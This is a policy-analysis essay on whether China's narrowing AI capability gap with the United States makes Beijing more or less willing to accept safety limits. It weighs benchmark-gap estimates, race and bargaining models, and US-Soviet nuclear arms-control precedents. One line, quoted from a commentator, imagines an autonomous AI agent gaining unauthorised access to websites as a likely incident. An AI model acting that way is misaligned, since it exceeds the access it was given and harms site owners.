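# Does Chinese progress in AI make Beijing more or less willing to accept safety concessions?

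## The question, the three answers to it, and the size of the gap

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence. American companies have stayed ahead throughout, but Chinese companies trail them by months, and by some measures the gap nearly closed in 2025 and 2026. In the same years the two governments began to discuss the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models of the day. Any agreement that went much beyond discussion would require China to limit its AI work, or open it to outside scrutiny, for the sake of safety. Analysts disagree about whether Chinese progress makes Beijing more or less willing to do that. The answer matters for American policy because Washington has some influence over how fast China advances, mainly through export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese buyers.

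The disagreement came into the open around Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The American company Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model that it described as exceptionally good at finding exploitable flaws in software. *Before parity*, an essay published in China Books Review that April, assumed that China would soon match Mythos (Anthropic's founder guessed six to twelve months). It compared AI to nuclear weapons and China to the Soviet Union, and concluded that the two countries could not have a credible conversation about control until Beijing had comparable capabilities. It argued that Washington should settle for a few principles in the meantime. Under one of them, the makers of a new model that crossed a defined threshold above the state of the art would observe a waiting period to give defenders time to catch up, and Beijing would promise the same if a Chinese model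 ever took the lead.

Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. McGuire is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and led US-China AI policy on Joe Biden's National Security Council. He estimated that China was eight months behind the United States and argued that Chinese leaders believed they could catch up. He thought an effective safety agreement was unattainable as long as they believed this and did not fear American reprisal for cheating. He proposed tightening export controls until the American lead grew to eighteen or twenty-four months. If the gap was wide and growing, he argued, Beijing would consider even modest limits on American models worth making concessions for.

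So both thought a serious agreement was out of reach in May 2026. They disagree about whether the gap has to widen or narrow for one to become more likely.

### Three views of what progress does

The capability gap is the distance between the best Chinese and American models, measured in months or test scores. Near-parity is a gap small enough that the trailing side can plausibly expect to close it.

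On the parity view, near-parity lowers Beijing's resistance to limits. *Before parity* relies on the Soviet precedent and leaves the mechanism mostly unstated, but one is easy to supply. A government that signs a limit when it is plainly behind formally accepts second place. Its public and its rivals will see this as yielding, so it loses face (political scientists call the domestic part an audience cost). A government that has nearly caught up loses less face, because the limit binds both sides about equally and so looks like a bargain between equals. The other side also now has its own reason to want the limit. If Beijing rejected an even-handed limit while its own press was calling the race almost level, that would count against the parity view.

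The overtaking view is that the same small gap makes Beijing less willing to accept limits. A country with no prospect of first place may give up little by accepting a limit, but one that is a few months behind and gaining would give up the lead and the markets and military advantages that come with it. Leaders and a public who expect to win will see restraint as a loss, and each successful release makes that loss larger. This view would be hard to reconcile with an offer from Beijing to slow its own frontier work just after a release that had brought it closer to the top.

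On the pressure view, Beijing accepts limits only when it is far behind and feels threatened. A country in that position gives up little by capping its own models and gains a good deal by capping its rival's. McGuire adds that it would also keep its word, since it would expect the United States to use its superior models to catch any cheating. A widening gap followed by walkouts, espionage or crash spending on chips would be evidence against this view. *Before parity* makes a similar prediction, that China's incentive for sabotage grows the further behind it believes itself to be.

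McGuire's diagnosis, that Beijing refuses because it still hopes to close the gap, supports the overtaking view. His remedy comes from the pressure view, and it does not follow from the diagnosis. A government that lost hope of catching up might sign an agreement, but it might also wait, steal what its rival had built, or try to stop the rival from using it. McGuire gives no case of China conceding because it had fallen further behind. He does cite two US-Soviet agreements from 1963 as a precedent, but he credits them to the fright of the Cuban Missile Crisis rather than to a gap in capabilities.

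McGuire lists letting China catch up among the ways to change Beijing's attitude to negotiation. He rejects it because Washington would then have to trust China to comply and not to turn its new capabilities against the United States. This is an objection to relying on an agreement between equals, and it leaves open whether equals would sign one.

A defender of the parity view can therefore accept McGuire's diagnosis for a China eight months behind and still expect the resistance to fade as the gap closes. Beijing's willingness to accept concessions may be high when China is far behind, low when it is close, and high again when it is level, in which case each view is right over part of the range. All three views predict a Chinese refusal at eight months, so distinguishing between them would require seeing Beijing's conduct change as the gap changes.

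### What counts as a concession

A safety concession, as the term is used here, is a step that limits or exposes a country's own AI work for the sake of safety, taken as part of an understanding with a rival. Such steps differ a great deal in cost, and it helps to rank them in five levels, from cheapest to dearest:

1. Talks. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that the previous official meeting had taken place two years earlier.
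2. Incident warnings. After their September 2026 summit the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country.
3. Declarations on use. In 2024 both countries agreed that a human, never an AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xiao, who is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber operations that neither side would carry out.
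4. Shared testing practice. Xiao proposes a joint technical working group that would compare methods of evaluating models and expectations for testing before release.
5. Verified limits on development. An example would be an agreement on pacing, that is, on deliberately slowing the rate at which frontier models improve, with inspectors able to check that both sides complied. McGuire thinks nobody could verify such a limit on China.

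Even the lower levels take work. Triolo points out that an incident channel needs domestic rules in each country that force companies to report, plus an agreed threshold for telling the other side. But nothing on the first three levels makes a Chinese model weaker. McGuire even counts talks as a gain for Beijing, because he thinks Chinese officials use them to seek access to American technology. If he is right, Beijing's readiness to talk is almost no evidence of whether it is ready to concede. The three views are best tested at the top of the list, where a concession means giving up secrecy or speed.

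Beijing may also object to a concession because the limit itself would slow Chinese companies, or it may be willing to accept the limit but dislike being seen to accept it from Washington. Xi does not appear to object to controls as such. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, which Xiao quotes, he called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems and said AI must always remain under human control. A text drafted in Washington would be harder for Beijing to accept. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they blame Soviet concessions for weakening the Soviet Union. Xiao, writing from the Chinese side, notes that Beijing has not published its own agenda for the new dialogue, so the United States has shaped much of what is being discussed. Xiao also asks both governments to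 avoid new sanctions just before a meeting.

Progress should affect the two kinds of resistance differently. Near-parity can make signing with Washington less embarrassing, but it doesn't reduce what a company about to take the lead would lose by accepting a limit, and probably increases it. One way to tell the two kinds apart would be to see whether Beijing accepts a limit from its own regulators, or from a body it helped to found, that it refuses in a bilateral text.

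### Two releases that changed perceptions

Much of the belief that China has nearly caught up comes from two models. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, released R1, which came close to the best American systems at lower cost. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) says DeepSeek was the first to upend global stock markets by showing that Chinese models could challenge the American lead. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* summarises Stanford University's AI Index, which found that R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025 and that the American lead was 2.7 percent by March 2026.

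Kimi K3 had a similar effect eighteen months later. Moonshot AI, another Beijing startup, released it on July 16, 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that combines many tests into a single Intelligence Index, ranked it third in the world, within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at roughly a third of the cost per task. Xiao describes shock in Silicon Valley. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies amid claims that they had copied American models, and China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of "AI hegemonism".

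K3 did less well in government tests. The British and American AI testing bodies had it attack a simulated company network in 32 steps (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. The testers also asked it to build attacks using 41 known flaws in the software engine behind the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was the ability to run any code on the target, which K3 never achieved and the strongest models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. These results were preliminary and covered a single field. By mid-September, newer American models had pushed K3 down to ninth place on the Artificial Analysis ranking.

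### How large the gap is

Several bodies have tried to express the gap in months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in the spring (CAISI, 2026) and then GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the same two models with closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks the whole field with an index built from many benchmarks. The most recent figures, from late November 2026, are in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

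| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, May 2026 | China and the United States in general, no method given | 8 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, five fields | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models | about 6 months overall, 4 on cyber tasks |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed frontier models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
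| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Best Chinese with best American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight with best closed models, any country | 4 months |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026, citing Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's four-month figure is the easiest to misuse, because it compares open-weight models with closed ones, wherever their makers are based, and so is not an estimate of China's position. AISI's range covers only one field. The lag there had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025, but Jack Clark (2026) adds in *Import AI 465* that it grows somewhat on long tasks, where a model has to carry an attack through many stages.

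CAISI's method shows how two honest readings of one model can differ by half a year. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. One way to picture the method is as fitting this formula to thousands of right and wrong answers. It gives each model a single capability number, and the lag is the time since American models reached the same number. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which is about eight months older. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked about two months behind.

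The choice of tests explains how estimates from much the same spring can put the gap at "2.7 percent" or at eight months. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Strong models get similar scores near the top of well-known tests, and a developer may also have tuned its model to them. Over CAISI's whole set, GPT-5.5 had about twelve times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

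Even once the tests are chosen, the gap is hard to measure in months. The commentator scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that companies release models in jumps, so a Chinese score usually falls between two American ones. On AISI's narrow cyber tests, V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scores between GPT-5 of August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 of November 2025. The lag is about eight months if counted from GPT-5 and about five if counted from Claude Opus 4.5. Scaling01 prefers to fit trend lines and measure the distance between them.

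The trend in the gap is clearer than its exact size. The gap had been narrowing, but it began to widen during 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model was three points behind Claude Fable 5 in July. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the best Chinese open-weight models by 53 to 44, according to an announcement archived by The Code. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 65 to 47, Tom's Hardware reports.

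Some of that widening comes from changes in how the gap is measured. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in September and again in the autumn. Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 by three points before the September change and by six after it. The rest of the widening seems to be real. Tom's Hardware points to tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in Asian data centres, and to better defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. It puts the possible gap at up to nine months. That would return China, which has only a small fraction of American computing power, roughly to where CAISI had found it in May.

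### The gap that Beijing perceives

All three views depend on what Chinese leaders expect. McGuire says Beijing refuses concessions because it believes it can catch up, and that it would change its mind if its leaders believed the gap was wide and growing. Test results won't change their minds if they haven't seen them or don't trust them. They have some reason to distrust CAISI's results, since CAISI belongs to a rival government and DeepSeek's own report is available to them.

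American opinion shows that beliefs about the gap can differ from measurements of it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, estimated the American lead at six to nine months in the early summer of 2026. Weeks later, The Next Web (2026) reports, he called GLM-5.2 "as good as" the models then available from OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI's tests put it about six months behind. Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many in Washington are still shocked by DeepSeek's R1 and see China as about to win whatever the benchmarks show. Qian asked people there how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. This evidence concerns American perceptions, and Chinese leaders may judge the gap either more soberly or less so.

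It is hard to establish from outside how large Chinese leaders believe the gap is. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October, put it at around 3 percent, "the lowest on record". A month earlier, the Artificial Analysis scores had implied a gap nearer 17 percent. China Daily is a state newspaper that publishes in English for foreign readers, so its headlines are weak evidence of what officials tell each other. McGuire notes that Chinese leaders and companies have repeatedly named American export controls as the biggest constraint on their AI development, which suggests they don't think the race is almost won. They may well believe that their models are nearly level with American ones but that their chips are not.

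If Chinese leaders did follow the swing of 2026, the three views imply different responses. Under the overtaking view, Beijing should have been most stubborn just after Kimi K3 and somewhat easier to deal with by November. Under the parity view, the reverse should have happened. Under the pressure view, little should have changed, because a nine-month lead is still only half the smaller lead that McGuire thought export controls could produce.

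## What theories of races and bargaining predict

A few mathematical models describe races for dangerous technologies, and most of them bear on what happens when the gap between the racers narrows. In the best-known result, rivals who know they are nearly level take less care. Most of these models predict how carefully each side behaves while it races, so using them to predict whether a government would accept an agreement takes a further argument, which doesn't always lead to the same conclusion. The best-known result seems to support the overtaking view, but a government that would cut corners in a close race might, for that very reason, welcome an agreement that let it avoid doing so.

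### A race in which both sides can see the gap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the simplest model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each has some capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

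Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore stays out as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level (or 1, if Δ/e is greater than 1). With e at 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.8. A leader ahead by only 0.1 chooses 0.2, so its AI will probably cause a disaster.

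This model doesn't include agreements, but its payoffs are enough to calculate what one would be worth. If the two teams signed a pact to take full precautions, the leader would still win, and the follower would get 1 − e, or 0.5, for certain. The follower could also secretly break the pact by cutting its precautions just enough to pass the leader.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Leader's safety in a race | Follower's payoff: race | Follower's payoff: pact | Follower's payoff: secret breach |
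|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | just under 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | just under 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | just under 0.9 |

As the follower catches up, it gains more from the pact because the race without one becomes more dangerous. This is a second mechanism for the parity view, separate from concerns about face. But the follower also gains more from cheating, since it has to give up fewer precautions to win, and this makes the pact harder to trust. When enmity is high (e = 1), the follower gets nothing from a rival's safe victory, so it has no reason to sign, whatever the size of the gap.

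The result also depends on the teams knowing each other's capability. If each team knows only its own, weaker teams take more risks than stronger ones. With two teams and e at 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.2, while one with a capability of 0.9 chooses 0.6. In this case, a follower becomes more careful as it makes progress.

### Luck, secrecy and four historical cases

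In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins. Research is rarely that predictable, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds chance to the model. Two states still choose their safety levels, but a higher score now only improves a state's odds of winning, by an amount that depends on a quantity called decisiveness. When decisiveness is low, a weaker state may win by chance and cutting corners on safety helps little, so even closely matched rivals stay careful. When it is high, a slight lead in performance nearly guarantees victory, and closely matched rivals cut corners the most.

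Openness about capabilities therefore lets rivals who are far apart see that they need not compete so hard, but it also reveals when the race is close. In one simulation with high enmity, openness lowered the risk of disaster until decisiveness reached about 6 and raised it beyond that, on a scale that starts at 0 and has no upper limit.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four cases. The space race was close and public. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States gave priority to its neglected satellite programme and launched its first satellite four months later. South Africa's hidden nuclear programme did not start a race, because its rivals didn't know how far it had got. The other two cases involve a large gap and bear directly on the pressure view. Most states that signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty knew that they were far behind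 the nuclear powers, and they accepted limits and inspection in return for help with civilian technology. In the missile race of the late 1950s, by contrast, the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States responded by building faster. By the time Washington learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

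A government that thinks it is far behind may accept a limit or may start a crash programme. In this account, the choice depends on whether everyone knows that the gap is large and that racing would be futile. Enmity also matters. North Korea, for example, was far behind and built a bomb anyway. McGuire's proposal depends on China behaving like the treaty's ordinary signatories, but China has far more resources than most of them, and the United States of the 1950s may be the better comparison. Four cases picked to illustrate a model can't settle this, but they do show that being behind is not enough on its own to make a government concede.

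### When catching up makes a country more careful

The effect reverses in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), which models racers that learn as they go. Each of two states has a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3. Both can see these levels, which rise by chance from one period to the next. In each period, a state can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its level. Deploying a version at the limit of a state's knowledge is riskier than deploying one it has had time to understand, and at level 3 the danger disappears. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is again enmity. Both sides lose 1 if there is a disaster.

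A state that is one level behind can compete only by deploying at the limit of its technology. If it catches up, it can deploy something equally capable at less risk. In one worked example, the chance of disaster on each attempt is 11 percent while the state is behind and 1 percent once it has caught up. Catching up therefore makes things safer if the state would have deployed while behind, which it will do if it badly wants not to lose and its inferior technology has a fair chance of working. If either condition fails, it waits to deploy until it has caught up, so a tie is more dangerous than a gap. When enmity is very low, nobody deploys until the technology is safe.

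Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, and those running neck and neck may not risk being caught cheating. The runner most likely to cheat is somewhat behind but could still win by cutting across the grass.

A China six to nine months behind, with AI models good enough to be useful to its army and companies, is roughly a capable laggard. Whether it is also a desperate one depends on how bad Beijing thinks losing would be. If it is desperate, progress from a hopeless position to a moderate gap would make Beijing more reckless, and progress from there to a tie would make it more careful. This could explain why Beijing might be most resistant in the middle of the range, as suggested earlier. However, the model is about deployment, not whether a country in that position would sign an agreement. Stafford and colleagues warn against using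 it as a reason to widen or narrow the gap between great powers, and suggest that reducing enmity, which never raises the risk in their model, may work better.

### What near-parity does to an agreement

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the side that is behind promises not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of coming first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. That middle range is also where a laggard may be most tempted to gamble. McGuire thinks Chinese officials are after technology in safety talks. Asking for it would be consistent with a real willingness to deal, because the laggard in this model accepts restraint in exchange for technology.

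In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies a mutual pause in frontier development. Each government most prefers to advance while the other pauses, followed by a joint pause, a joint race, and pausing alone. Without inspection, both race. With inspection, the pause can hold if a government that discovers a secret programme still has time to restart its own. Gan calls this time the response window. For a leader facing a follower that cheats, it is roughly the time the follower would need to catch up.

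The pause works only if monitoring deters cheating and burdens neither government by more than that government gains from the pause. Deterrence requires at least ξ/w detections a month, where w is the window in months and ξ measures how tempting cheating is. In the main example, ξ is 0.383 and the governments will accept at most 0.0556 detections a month, so the window must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months.

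The follower in that example is six months behind, but it would need twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped, because most of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there is less to pick up as it gets closer. The pause can therefore begin, but both countries go on installing chips, so a secret programme would move faster the later it started. After 18.9 months, it could move too fast for the agreement to hold, even though neither side's models have changed. The result is different when the two countries are more alike.

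| Position of the follower | Window at the start, in months | How long the pause can last |
|---|---|---|
| Six months behind (main example) | 12.0 | 18.9 months |
| Six months behind, about half as dependent on the leader's ideas | 7.6 | 2.5 months |
| Six months behind, with as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 | cannot start |
| Level in models and computing; a 12-month secret lead would be decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 months |
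| Level in models and computing; a six-month secret lead would be decisive | 6.0 | cannot start |

The table is mostly evidence against the parity view. It also shows that parity in models and parity in computing power have different effects, a distinction the public argument misses. A country that is close in models but short of chips, as China was in 2026, can't gain a quick lead by starting in secret, so its rival can risk trusting it for longer. The pause fails when the two countries have equal computing power. Halving the cost of monitoring would help a great deal, because a follower with equal computing power could then join the pause.

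Slowing the follower lengthens the window, which gives some support to McGuire's remedy, though he doesn't make this argument himself. If the follower's own research ran a quarter slower, it would need 13.5 months to catch up instead of 12, and if ideas spread half as fast, it would need 14.9. A longer window would make an agreement easier for Washington to police, but it would give Beijing no new reason to want one.

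On Beijing's own motives, Gan finds, contrary to the overtaking view, that greater confidence makes the follower more cooperative. In the main example, each side expects to win half of the control that would come out of an open race. If the follower instead expects 55 percent, the pause lasts 25.7 months, and if it expects 45 percent, the pause lasts 10.8 months. This is because Gan assumes that a pause preserves whatever share each side expected to win, so a rising follower gives up nothing by stopping. The overtaking view assumes instead that a pause freezes today's ranking.

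The overtaking view's assumption can be put into Gan's formulas. Suppose the pause would leave the follower with a quarter of the control, and ignore the cost of monitoring. Gan's example gives an open race a 40 percent chance of catastrophe and a joint pause 10 percent. At those odds, the follower would refuse to pause only if it expected to win more than three-quarters of the control by racing. If it thought racing was no more dangerous than pausing, it would refuse if it expected to win more than about 42 percent. Whether ambition blocks an agreement therefore depends heavily on how dangerous Beijing believes the race to be, which cannot be inferred from the size of the gap.

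These figures are not forecasts. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The clock also rests on the assumption that being overtaken temporarily is a serious loss. In the main example, a follower that cheated throughout a three-year pause would pass the frozen leader but still reach the final level of AI after it. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain nothing by cheating.

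### Washington's reasons and Beijing's

Soon after DeepSeek released R1, Goldstein and Salib (2025) made the best-known argument that near-parity favours a deal, in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. They compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a nine-and-a-half-mile head start may as well run. If both runners are at the starting line and can agree to call off the race, they should. Near-parity in AI likewise makes losing a real possibility, so a government that is averse to being permanently dominated should give up a chance of triumph to avoid that risk.

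If a big lead is worth disproportionately more than a small one, they add, the race has what they call momentum, meaning that each further step ahead gains more than the last. Effort then brings the least benefit when the two sides are level, because the first steps gain little and the opponent can match them. They propose a jointly governed US-Chinese laboratory at the frontier, so that both countries would get powerful AI at about the same time.

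Goldstein and Salib say that cooperation would serve both countries, but their argument is about Washington's choice. The United States had the lead, and DeepSeek's progress was evidence of how much of that lead remained. China's incentives, as the trailing runner in the race, change in the opposite direction. A runner with ten miles left would gladly cancel a race against an opponent with half a mile left, but the opponent would have no reason to agree. As the gap closes, the trailing runner has less to fear and so becomes less willing to cancel, while the leader becomes more willing.

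For Beijing, this means that an agreement can become more likely near parity even though China has become less willing, because the United States has become more willing. A treaty between two equally advanced powers would therefore be weak evidence for the parity view unless it was clear which side had become more willing. The speed of China's progress also matters, because a country that has just closed a large gap quickly has good reason to expect to win and may well prefer to keep racing. This is the overtaking view, which an analogy with two runners standing at the starting line leaves out.

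### An illustration with invented numbers

It helps to put the considerations so far into one inequality. Suppose Beijing accepts a mutual limit on frontier development if

S − F ≥ P − R.

S is the value to Beijing of the position the limit would lock in, and F is the loss of face from accepting the limit. P is the prize Beijing expects from continuing to race, allowing for the chance of losing. R is the harm it expects from racing, including harm from its rival's AI. The numbers below are invented, have no unit, and only illustrate how the terms interact.

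| Beijing's situation | S − F (accept) | P − R (race) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind, unthreatened | 15 − 15 = 0 | 10 − 5 = 5 | refuse |
| Far behind, threatened | 15 − 15 = 0 | 2 − 25 = −23 | accept |
| Near-parity, modest hopes | 45 − 5 = 40 | 45 − 15 = 30 | accept |
| Near-parity, expecting to overtake | 45 − 20 = 25 | 65 − 15 = 50 | refuse |

In the first two rows, China is far behind and gets the same poor offer, which makes its second place official and brings a large loss of face. Beijing refuses if it sees little danger in American AI, and accepts if it sees serious danger and thinks its own chances in the race are close to nil. Near-parity triples the value of what the limit locks in, which is enough for Beijing to accept if its hopes are modest. If Beijing expects to overtake, that value rises from 45 to 65, but the loss of face rises from 5 to 20, and it refuses again.

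Progress changes all four terms at once, and theory doesn't establish which change is largest. If China starts far behind but unthreatened and ends up near parity with modest hopes, progress makes it more willing to accept the limit. If it starts far behind and frightened and ends up near parity expecting to overtake, progress makes it less willing. Even the effect on R is uncertain, because better Chinese models would help defend against American ones but would also be more dangerous in themselves.

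The invented numbers also separate resistance to the limit itself from resistance to being seen to accept it from Washington. If diplomats could remove the face cost, the unthreatened China that is far behind would accept, by 15 to 5, but the China that expects to overtake would still refuse, by 50 to 45. Careful wording and a neutral venue can win over a government that is embarrassed, but they are much less effective with one that thinks it is about to win. R would have to rise from 15 to 40 before that government changed its mind.

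Surveys of Chinese opinion can measure part of F. P is harder to observe, partly because it depends on what Beijing thinks the race is for. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, Beijing may value being first much less than these models assume, and it could give up fairly little by accepting a limit on only the most advanced systems. Smaller concessions, such as an incident hotline, barely affect S or P.

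### What the models leave out

Every model here treats a country as one decision-maker. Gan says that the agreement game does not model how laboratories and governments within a country would interact. In practice, a regulator may worry mostly about R and an AI company mostly about P, while the face cost falls on political leaders. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on the engineer Eric Drexler's blog, adds that military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and politicians understand the uncertainties differently even within one government. A successful AI release might change policy by giving companies more influence, even if none of these people changed their minds.

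The models also tend to assume that each side judges the race correctly, or at least knows the odds. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments are likely to judge the balance between them differently. Both could sincerely expect to win. In the illustration, Beijing and Washington could each put P at 65. At least one of them would be wrong, but no limit would satisfy both. The missile race of the 1950s was a milder case of the same problem.

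These theories also leave out status. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention in a note that winning a technology race may bring prestige, but the payoffs in their model are economic and military. Their article also reports that the United States spent over 4 percent of its federal budget on its space agency from 1964 to 1966, which is hard to explain by the Moon's military value. Status is related to face cost but can have the opposite effect. Wanting to be first gives a government another reason to race, but one that wants its rival to recognise it as an equal may value an agreement partly because signing it brings that recognition. Whether the Soviet Union valued the SALT agreements in this way has to be judged from the nuclear record.

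Finally, S has the value shown in the table only if the other side complies with the limit. This doesn't matter in race models without agreements. Gan accounts for compliance but probably makes it too easy to verify, by assuming that inspectors' findings are always true and public and that the only drawback of monitoring is the resources it uses. Gan cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two political scientists who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself endanger a country. Letting foreign inspectors count chips and audit data centres could reveal how far behind China is in computing power, or how it has done so well with so little. Either risk would give Beijing a reason to refuse a limit it would otherwise accept.

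## Nuclear arms control before and after parity: the Soviet Union and China

People who expect near-parity to make Beijing easier to deal with usually have the Soviet Union in mind. Moscow rejected an American plan for nuclear control when it had no bomb, built missiles until it had roughly caught up, and then signed the first limits on both countries' nuclear forces. That sequence fits the parity view well, but Moscow had also signed two agreements while it was plainly weaker, and détente, the easing of tension that came with parity, ended within about ten years. China's own nuclear record has so far been less encouraging.

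### From the Baruch Plan to Glassboro

In 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. That June the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed at the United Nations that all countries surrender their nuclear technology to an international body, which would control the raw materials and do all the dangerous work. Moscow refused and tested its first bomb in August 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Among these, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics.

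The Soviet response to the American bomb is a hard case for the pressure view. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons, and its rival had just used them on two cities, yet it chose a crash programme to build its own. McGuire could correctly reply that Stalin still expected to catch up, but if an American monopoly didn't destroy that expectation, it's unclear why a two-year lead in AI would destroy Beijing's.

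The pressure view fits the events of 1963 better. The Soviet Union was still far behind that year, with about 4,000 warheads of all kinds by later estimates, against about 28,000 American ones. In June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals, and in August they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which left only underground tests legal. Wu Riqiang, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, agrees with McGuire that both agreements resulted from the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Wu writes in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition* (2021) that both sides felt the threat of nuclear war after the crisis.

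So the Soviet Union did sign agreements while it was frightened and had the weaker arsenal, but it didn't give up much. Wu notes that the test ban put no substantive restriction on either side's weapons development, and it needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. The hotline belongs on the second of the five levels of concession described earlier, along with incident warnings. The test ban is harder to place because it limited how the two countries tested weapons but not how many they built.

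McGuire also slightly overstates the case in writing that US-Soviet nuclear negotiations produced nothing of substance before the Cuban missile crisis. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing while they negotiated a ban. Wu reports that they came very close to agreeing on one before a planned summit in Paris fell through in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. It had therefore kept to a mutual pause for nearly three years without a treaty, while still behind in nuclear weapons and before the crisis that supposedly taught it to value restraint.

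Soviet leaders also seem to have learned from the Cuban missile crisis that they should build more missiles. American officials counted about 340 Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles in October 1966 and about 720 a year later. The United States had stopped its own buildup at 1,054 launchers.

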